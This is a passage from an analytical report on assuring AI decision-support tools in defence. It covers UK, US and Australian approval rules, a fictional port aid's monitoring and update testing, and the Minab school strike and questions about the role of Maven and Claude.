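To look for missing hazards, two groups can each write a hazard list before seeing the team's list. If one group finds nine hazards, the other finds eight, and six appear on both lists, a method ecologists use to count animals estimates a total of 9 × 8 / 6 = 12. The groups have found 11 between them, so about one is probably missing. This is probably an underestimate, because both groups tend to overlook the same obscure hazards. Each group should include people who use and maintain the equipment.

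Reviewers have to check the status of each hazard as well as whether the list is complete. H73 was already on the Nimrod's list, so a complete list would not have saved the aircraft. Haddon-Cave cites a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly about diagrams which state that all identified hazards are acceptably mitigated, but refer the reader to a hazard log that does not fully support that claim. A rule against signing a safety case while a potentially fatal hazard is unassessed would have stopped the Nimrod case.

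The decision need not be the same for the whole tool. For the fictional aid, it might read:

| Function | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending hails | Evidence supports the claims | Approve |
| Recommending interceptions | Two vessels may need intercepting at once on about seven nights a year | Approve once the port commander has a second boat on call, with a deadline of 1 March |
| Recommending referral for engagement | Officers caught five of six planted errors, so the true catch rate could be as low as 42 per cent | Refuse; the team may resubmit after a larger trial |

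Every condition needs an owner, a deadline and a consequence if nobody meets it, or it becomes another open entry. Whoever refuses approval should state what evidence would change the decision. If the accountable person overrules the reviewers, they should give their reasons in the same record.

### Whether British defence can do this yet

Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026) groups the practical difficulties of applying JSP 936 under eight themes. These include the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, human-AI interaction and ethics, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the directive is a foundation for governance, but that applying it will take better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations.

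Their method was a structured interpretive review of the directive's requirements. Such a review can identify a requirement that is too vague to apply, but it can't establish how often real projects fail to meet it or which of the eight difficulties causes the most harm. Somebody would have to follow projects through assurance to find that out.

In its cover note to JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts part of the criticism. It describes the directive as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. A reviewer may therefore receive an incomplete case that the ministry allows, and should ask for a list of the unmet requirements and the date the team expects to meet each one.

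Seventeen defence organisations have each nominated a responsible AI senior officer, who reports every year on how the organisation governs AI. *Laying the Groundwork*, the UK Ministry of Defence's October 2025 summary of the first reports, describes this work as being at a "formative stage". All the officers named a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people as the main challenge. More than half the organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training, and some reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms.

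The officers were assessing their own organisations, so the summary's finding that governance matches the level of AI activity rests on weak evidence. The staff shortage is more believable, although officers who request more staff have some interest in reporting one. The officers do not test or certify systems, and their annual statements cannot replace a review of a particular tool.

The shortage also makes Haddon-Cave's advice to work in-house difficult to follow. JSP 936 requires teams to bring in outside organisations where their own competence falls short. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends that the ministry buy testing and validation directly from accredited firms, separately from the AI system. This is safer than buying the whole case from the manufacturer, as the ministry did for the Nimrod, but the ministry would still need somebody who can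 judge whether the testing is good. CSIS also recommends publishing the minimum assurance required at each level of risk, which would give reviewers a common standard.

### Who approves

In Britain the level of approval depends on an ethical risk rating, which combines impact and likelihood:

| Rating | Who approves under JSP 936 |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, a top civil servant in the ministry, or ministers by exception |
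| Major | Defence-wide bodies, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The individual command or organisation, which may delegate further |

The rating can send a tool to ministers even if its budget is too small to do so. Uses of AI that are novel, contentious or part of an attack receive special attention and go to the ministry's AI policy unit when the ethical risk warrants it. If an AI system is causing severe harm, the organisation must safely halt the system's use or development until it can manage the risk.

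The weakness is that the rating uses residual risk, which assumes the controls work as intended. Suppose the fictional team rates the aid "moderate" because it expects officers to catch almost every stale referral. The navy can then approve the aid without referring the decision to a higher authority. If officers miss half of those referrals, the right rating may be "severe". A team that overestimates its controls therefore also avoids review by the senior people most able to question them. The reviewers should recalculate the rating with the most important control failing, and tell the approver if the level changes.

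*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* raises a related concern about a risk toolkit that the British government published for the public sector in September. The toolkit lets teams lower their residual-risk score by recording an independent test, even if the testers used the same family of model as the system being tested.

The American rules start with weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon reissued the directive on 25 January 2023, according to the Australian Army site The Cove, and that text still appears to be current.

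In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a former official whose office rewrote the directive explains that it does not ban autonomous weapons or mention a human in the loop. The human judgment the directive requires can come before launch. Some autonomous weapons need two extra reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. Non-lethal systems and those that defend bases and ships are exempt from these reviews, but all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons go through ordinary testing and evaluation.

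Standalone decision support therefore seems to fall outside the directive, because software that only recommends an action is not a weapon system. If engineers built the same software into a weapon's controls, they would presumably have to evaluate it as part of the weapon. Oddly, a missile that picks out a warship by itself may need two senior reviews, while a tool that nominates hundreds of people for attack may need neither, because a person approves each name.

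Other rules are meant to cover such tools, but they are looser. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) followed a hypothetical targeting tool through the planning phase of the Pentagon's software acquisition process. It found extensive guidance on responsible AI, but no dedicated document for human oversight and no link between that guidance and the mandatory review gates. Under the written policy, a programme could pass every gate without a proper plan for oversight. The study analysed policy, so it does not establish that real programmes do this.

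Australia makes one official answerable at each stage. Its Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) cover all AI in use by the forces and the department, including decision support. An Accountable Officer must document and accept the tool's risks, limits and controls, and choose how people will supervise it. When a tool moves from acquisition into service, the officers must document the transfer. An officer who delegates a task remains accountable. This makes clear whom to ask after a failure. But the settings contain no equivalent of the British ladder, so a reviewer can't tell from them which risks are too serious for that officer to accept alone.

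### Does a decision tool need a weapons review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review whether international law would prohibit the use of new weapons, means or methods of warfare in some or all circumstances. The Australian settings require staff to seek legal advice as early as possible on whether and when AI in a weapon system needs such a review. They contain no such requirement for a tool that only advises.

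The argument for including decision tools is that "means and methods" must cover more than weapons, or the words would add nothing. A force that lets software nominate its targets has arguably changed its method of attack, even if it uses the same weapons. A review before fielding could also catch a fault that would otherwise recur in every strike, such as a ranking that treats a common civilian habit as a sign of hostility.

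On the other hand, the tool does not injure anyone by itself, and the commander must still apply the law to each attack. It is also hard to decide which tools need legal review, because maps, spreadsheets and weather forecasts all influence targeting, and lawyers could not review every update to them.

The disagreement is about whether a method of warfare includes how a force chooses its targets or only how it attacks them. A workable test would be whether the tool's output normally affects whom or what the force attacks, and whether the person deciding could realistically reach a different answer. By this test, the fictional aid's advice on hailing needs no weapons review, but its referrals for engagement need legal advice. Getting that advice is a small burden compared with discovering a legal problem after an attack.

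### When the supplier holds the model

A reviewer can't trace evidence to raw data that the supplier won't release. JSP 936 requires the same confidence in a bought system as in one the ministry built. It also requires teams to assure and document the provenance of all training and test data, including third-party data. A supplier of a large language model trained on much of the public internet probably can't fully meet the provenance requirement. The team would then have to use the directive's tailoring provision and assess the extra risk.

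One solution is a modular case, in which the supplier keeps its part of the argument confidential and the buyer sees only the claims it supports. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* discusses this approach and treats the conflict between secrecy and safety as fundamental. For the port, a cleared independent reviewer could inspect the hidden part at the supplier's premises. If the supplier refuses, the navy has to rely on its own trials and narrow its claim to what those trials support. The navy can still fully assure the enforcement point, which it owns.

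Contracts can prevent some of these problems. CSIS recommends placing training data, model weights and configuration files with a neutral third party, so that the ministry can recover them if the supplier fails or refuses access. CSIS also wants suppliers to disclose the other companies' models and the foreign computing services their products depend on, and to give notice before they withdraw a service. Large suppliers may resist handing over weights that were expensive to train, so the ministry would need to ask before it signs, while it can still choose another supplier.

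The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what can happen when the two sides have not settled such questions. In July 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement worth up to $200 million to prototype AI for national security. Wei and Shu, drawing on press reports, recount that by March 2026 the Pentagon was treating the company as a supply-chain risk after they disagreed about limits on the model's use, especially in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

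Anthropic stated that current systems are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The government disagreed, and the Pentagon's January AI strategy calls for "any lawful use" of AI. Both positions have merit. A developer often knows its model's failures better than any customer does. The state is legally accountable for military action and has good reason not to let a company set its limits.

The trade association techUK calls the episode an assurance failure, because the US military had no independent way to evaluate the model and no adequate substitute (*The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*). This is right about reliability, which tests can measure, but less convincing about surveillance, where the two sides could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the use is acceptable.

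A supplier's warnings and licence terms both matter to a reviewer. If the developer warns that a model is unreliable for some task, that warning is a defeater that the case must address. If the licence forbids a use within the written scope, the supplier may block the tool when the watch needs it. Wei and Shu suggest asking whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. The port can test this by switching the model off during an exercise.

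### How much review before fielding

The case for speed is strongest when people are already making mistakes that the tool would prevent. The UK Ministry of Defence has set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce because it considers the need urgent, and a fast lane in place since April is meant to award software and AI contracts in three months. According to CSIS, contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. The former official writing in War on the Rocks argues that some delay occurs because Pentagon staff wrongly believe that the directive bans autonomous weapons or restricts research on them.

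Those who want fuller review can point to the Nimrod, where nearly four years of work produced no real scrutiny, so time spent is a poor measure of how thorough a review was. The US Congress has also asked for more systematic checks. Its defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. The framework would help most if it closed the gap in the acquisition process and required a plan for human oversight before a tool could pass a gate.

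The two aims conflict less than they seem to. Kapusta and colleagues attribute slow adoption partly to uncertainty about testing and assurance, which clear criteria would reduce. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to build the assurance case alongside the design, so that reviewers don't receive all of it at the end, when changes are most expensive. CSIS would require evidence at each stage of a fast-lane contract, in proportion to the risk.

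Rough arithmetic can help with the conflict that remains. Suppose the fictional aid would prevent one harmful mistake a month, and a full review would take three months. Three preventable mistakes would then happen during the review. Suppose also that a serious defect, if the review did not catch it, would cause 30 mistakes before anyone corrected it. The review is worth the delay if the chance of finding such a defect is above 3/30, or 10 per cent. In a war the aid might prevent five mistakes a month, which would raise the threshold to 50 per cent if nothing else changed. But more traffic and more tired officers would probably also make a defect more harmful, which would lower the threshold.

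The calculation treats all mistakes as equal, so the navy should never rely on it to decide whether to field a function that can contribute to a death. The calculation also assumes that the navy must field the whole aid or none of it. If the port starts using the aid's recommendations to hail while the reviewers examine the rest, it gets part of the benefit immediately, and the reviewers can take the time they need over referrals for engagement.

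## Keeping assurance after fielding and investigating incidents

The accountable person accepts a case for one version of a tool in one set of conditions, and both start to change as soon as people use the tool. In the maintenance phase of Kapusta and colleagues' framework, the team has to notice and act on these changes. It should therefore decide before fielding which changes would invalidate the case and what would happen if they occurred.

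### What can invalidate an accepted case

For the fictional port aid, the plan might look like this:

| Change | Signal to watch | Threshold (fictional) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New theatre | Place, traffic and weather, compared with the written scope | Any move to another port, or more than 5 per cent of a month's watch hours outside tested conditions | After a move, withdraw the aid until it passes local trials; at the home port, show tracks without a ranking and retest |
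| Changed rules of engagement | New orders from headquarters, or a partner's new caveat | Any change | Refer interceptions to the duty commander until the new rules pass the hand-worked cases |
| Retrained or replaced model | The model's digital fingerprint | Any difference from the approved version | Keep the approved version running and retest the new one |
| New data feed | Sources, formats and delays of incoming data | Any new source, or a known one whose typical delay doubles for an hour | Stop counting the source towards the two-sensor rule until it passes tests |
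| Adversary's adaptation | Conflicts between broadcast identities and camera images | One confirmed deception, or twice the usual number of conflicts in a week | Refer interceptions to the duty commander; have the red team copy the tactic |
| Users who stop checking | Planted errors that officers catch in a monthly simulator session | Eight or fewer out of 20 | Require a second approver for interceptions, reduce the workload and retest |

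Several thresholds are "any change", because a different fingerprint can be spotted without statistics. The threshold for officers, which is catching eight or fewer of 20 planted errors, does need statistics. Officers who normally catch 60 per cent of planted errors will reach that threshold by bad luck in about 6 per cent of sessions. If their true catch rate falls to 30 per cent, one session will detect the fall 89 per cent of the time. Lowering the threshold to six would cut false alarms to under 1 per cent, but a session would then miss that fall 39 per cent of the time.

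Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a proposal for monitoring robots after certification, express the general idea as a distance. If B is the region of behaviour and conditions that the certification covered, and S(t) is the system's state at time t, then:

Δ(t) = the shortest distance from S(t) to any point in B

The system complies while Δ(t) is zero or within an agreed margin. Eide and Holt accept that nobody can measure this distance directly, so a team monitors several substitutes, such as the signals in the table.

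To guard against false alarms, they also set a single bad reading aside until a repeat or a check of its origin confirms it, and they add confirmed failures to the tests permanently. If a tool's authority depended on the worst reading ever recorded, every sensor fault would reduce it further, and a tool in long service would end up with none. This approach works for most of the aid's functions, but a wrong referral for engagement should suspend that function immediately, because waiting for a repeat could lead to a death.

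Their advice on gradual changes in the environment is less convincing. They would recertify the system or revise its scope without reducing its authority, arguing that the system itself has not got worse. But recertification may take weeks, and the watch officer needs advice during that time. The port should reduce the aid's authority while it retests, as Shajari's model does when evidence stops applying.

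### What British policy requires

The UK Ministry of Defence sets the duties for this phase mainly in four paragraphs of JSP 936:

- Paragraph 172: after any update, including retraining, teams must test both old and new behaviour. They are looking for drift and for "catastrophic forgetting", where a model loses an ability it used to have.
- Paragraph 179: teams must monitor the environment to confirm that the tool is still within its operating scope.
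- Paragraph 180: they must monitor the AI's performance against its operational requirements.
- Paragraph 181: if a team plans to modify the AI, it must have procedures that keep its behaviour acceptable and manage any change in risk.

Other paragraphs require the team to show that performance is still satisfactory after a substantive change to the host system, such as a new processor or operating system. The team must also involve users in testing after retraining.

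The directive calls for monitoring at an "appropriate" rate, which the team chooses. The team could base the rate on how much harm could build up between checks. Suppose a fault makes 10 per cent of the fictional aid's 40 recommendations an hour wrong, and officers catch 60 per cent of the errors. They would approve 1.6 wrong recommendations an hour, or about 19 in a twelve-hour watch. A daily check would limit wrong approvals to about that number, while a monthly check could allow more than 570.

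### A supplier update at the fictional port

Suppose the supplier delivers tracking model 3.3 to replace 3.2 and promises steadier tracks in haze. The new fingerprint does not match the approved one, so 3.2 keeps running while the team works through the update:

1. Ask the supplier for a full list of changes, including training data and software libraries.
2. Rerun the stored test cases.
3. Run 3.3 on live data for 14 nights without showing its output to the officers.
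4. Have the red team repeat its earlier attacks.
5. Test officers with the new version.
6. Accept, restrict or refuse the update.

On the stored cases, version 3.3 does slightly better than version 3.2. Over the 14 nights, the two disagree on 84 of about 6,700 recommendations. Reviewers need to examine only those 84 to compare the versions, although this won't reveal cases where both are wrong. The harbour master's arrivals list and the camera recordings show which version was right in 63 of the disagreements. Version 3.3 was right in 45 and version 3.2 in 18, which looks like a clear improvement.

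However, 11 of those 18 cases involve two vessels close together. Version 3.3 steadies its tracks partly by joining nearby radar echoes, so a small boat behind a large ship can disappear. The red team repeats its earlier tactic of following a ferry, and version 3.2 shows the trailing boat in 27 of 30 runs, while version 3.3 shows it in only 12. The team refuses the update, sends the cases to the supplier and keeps them as permanent tests.

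The supplier's next version, 3.4, shows the trailing boat in all 60 runs, which puts the failure rate below about 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. But the officers now catch only seven of 20 planted errors, perhaps because they have heard that the update fixed the aid. The port fields 3.4 and requires a second approver for interceptions until officers pass two sessions in a row. If their catch rate were still 30 per cent, they would have an 11 per cent chance of passing one session by luck, but only about a 1 per cent chance of passing two in a row.

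If the supplier hosts the model, the navy may have no fingerprint to compare. It can instead send the same 50 stored inputs every night and look for changed answers. If an unannounced update alters 5 per cent of answers, the test has a 92 per cent chance of revealing at least one changed answer. A language model's answers also vary without an update, so the navy should run each input many times and compare how often each answer appears.

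American policy allows less time for such work. The Pentagon's January strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, and a board can waive testing requirements that are not in statute. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue that generative models change too often for a single test before deployment to be enough. In May the Pentagon increased the number of approved suppliers of frontier models on its most classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate the models. A deadline is useful because slow approval leaves staff with older models that may make more mistakes. The port's 14 nights of comparison would fit within 30 days, but the wait for a corrected version probably would not. A better rule would require the Pentagon to decide within 30 days and allow it to refuse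 a model.

### When nobody learns whether the tool was right

Monitoring performance requires knowing the right answer, and a decision support tool often affects whether anyone learns it. At the port, the patrol crew learn what an intercepted vessel was, but nobody boards the vessels that the aid ranked low. The navy can therefore count needless interceptions much more easily than missed threats. Visiting a random sample of low-ranked vessels helps, but not much when threats are rare. If one ignored vessel in 200 deserved a visit, a random sample of 60 would have a 74 per cent chance of including none that did.

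Strikes are harder to check because the attack destroys much of the evidence. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) describes how US forces assess a strike in up to three stages. The early stages cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the last stage, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A missile can hit the building planners chose even if they were wrong about what it was, so an accurate hit doesn't show that the target was correctly identified.

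When staff check past strikes for mistakes, how they select the strikes matters as much as how many they check. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes, establishes the target's identity in 300 of them and finds six mistakes. If staff checked whichever strikes were easiest, the other 700 could all have been right or all wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 70.6 per cent. If they chose the 300 at random, the rate is probably between 0.7 and 4.3 per cent.

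Feldstein told Congress in September that the Pentagon should review operations afterwards to check whether AI-assisted systems identified targets correctly. At the same hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties also record whether AI was involved. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, says the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

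The Pentagon has become less able to track civilian harm. In May its inspector general published a review of the department's progress on its 2022 plan to reduce such harm. According to Military Times, the review found that the department had lost or reassigned staff, that funding for a platform to manage civilian-harm data had ended, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. The loss of the platform matters most for assurance, because shared records would let analysts see whether the same fault, such as an out-of-date target file, kept recurring. The review covered civilian-harm work in general rather than AI, so it is not evidence that AI has increased mistakes, but it suggests that the Pentagon would struggle to notice if it had.

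### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to Just Security, munitions experts found that fragments from the site were consistent with the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that no other country in the war is known to operate. A preliminary US inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible. The school, which had a public website, had once been inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but satellite images showed that by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance.

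The death toll remains uncertain. Iranian state media count 168 children and 14 adults. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Bulgarian article *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца* attributes the same 156 and 120 to the local prosecutor's office, so these figures may come from a single count. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties and identified victims by name, records at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Some press figures are higher than that, including the "at least 175" in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

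The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, as O'Connor reported, and none appear to be public as of 5 December. A general from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April, according to members of Congress. On 19 May the head of the command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). The only official findings available come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It found that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target.

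Press accounts of the cause rely heavily on anonymous officials. Many outlets repeat two investigations, by CNN in July and Bloomberg in September, so there is less independent evidence than one would expect from the number of articles.

CNN's sources said much of the data behind the opening targets, including the Guard site, was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Bloomberg's investigation, carried in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that officials used imagery about seven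 years old that did not show the school. This is puzzling because a commercial image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The imagery may have been older than reported, or it may have covered only the naval base.

CNN's sources also said that the targeting platform warned users about out-of-date records, and that senior commanders approved targets anyway for "expediency". According to Antena 3's *CNN*, a senior officer had to approve a flagged target before it could join the strike list.

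In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was the more likely explanation. By September, officials involved in the inquiry were telling Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Both accounts could be true if the software worked as designed and staff depended on a check that nobody had built into it. The second account is harder to reconcile with CNN's, in which commanders set warnings aside, though the warnings may have appeared in a different system from the one staff were using.

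Bloomberg's sources also blamed cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no team member reviewed the site before the strike. It is unclear whether a review would have identified the school.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data that go into Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence. It also said that nothing shows its software was to blame for the strike. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", and a Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. The Pentagon otherwise says the investigation continues.

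Accounts of Claude's wider role in the war differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The New York Times, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Analysts had classified the Minab site as military years before the war, so the mistake probably did not start with a language model. A model could still have repeated the classification or raised the site's priority. No public record shows whether Claude processed the Minab entry, whether Maven ranked the site or only displayed it, or what the approving officer saw.

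### What an investigator needs to know

Investigators can answer some questions about a strike like this from physical evidence and interviews. For others they need the trace of the recommendation:

| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| What hit the building, and who fired it? | Missile fragments, video and launch records |
| What was the building on that day? | Satellite images, the school's website and witnesses |
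| Who approved the target, and under what authority? | Signed orders and interviews |
| What did the target record contain at the time? | A trace, or a database backup from that day |
| Did software propose or rank the site, or only display an existing entry? | Only a trace |
| Which models, prompts and rules processed it? | Only a trace |
| Was a warning about old data on the approver's screen, and for how long? | Only a trace; interviews give people's memories of it |
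| Would current data have changed the recommendation? | Only a replay from a trace, using the same software versions |
| Was it reasonable to rely on the result? | A legal judgment based on all these answers and on the tests before fielding |

Investigators should therefore secure the logs and a copy of every software version before anyone repairs the tool. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. If nobody kept the earlier version, a replay now would test different software. The repair also needs its own assurance, because staff who already expected Maven to catch old data may now check even less. Nobody has published how many faults the new functions miss.

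The last stage of the damage assessment had not begun by early July. A US official told Cohen that the formal investigation replaced it, but another source said both could have gone ahead together. The second view is more persuasive, because analysts can review imagery without deciding who was at fault. Cohen's sources also said that Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, even though commanders who were still ordering strikes could have learned from them.

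It makes sense to protect testimony, because witnesses may say less if they expect everyone to read it. But investigators can share a fault without naming the person who reported it. Within days of the strike, Central Command could have told its staff that Maven might not flag old records. It could also have had them search the strike list for other fixed sites with records of a similar age.
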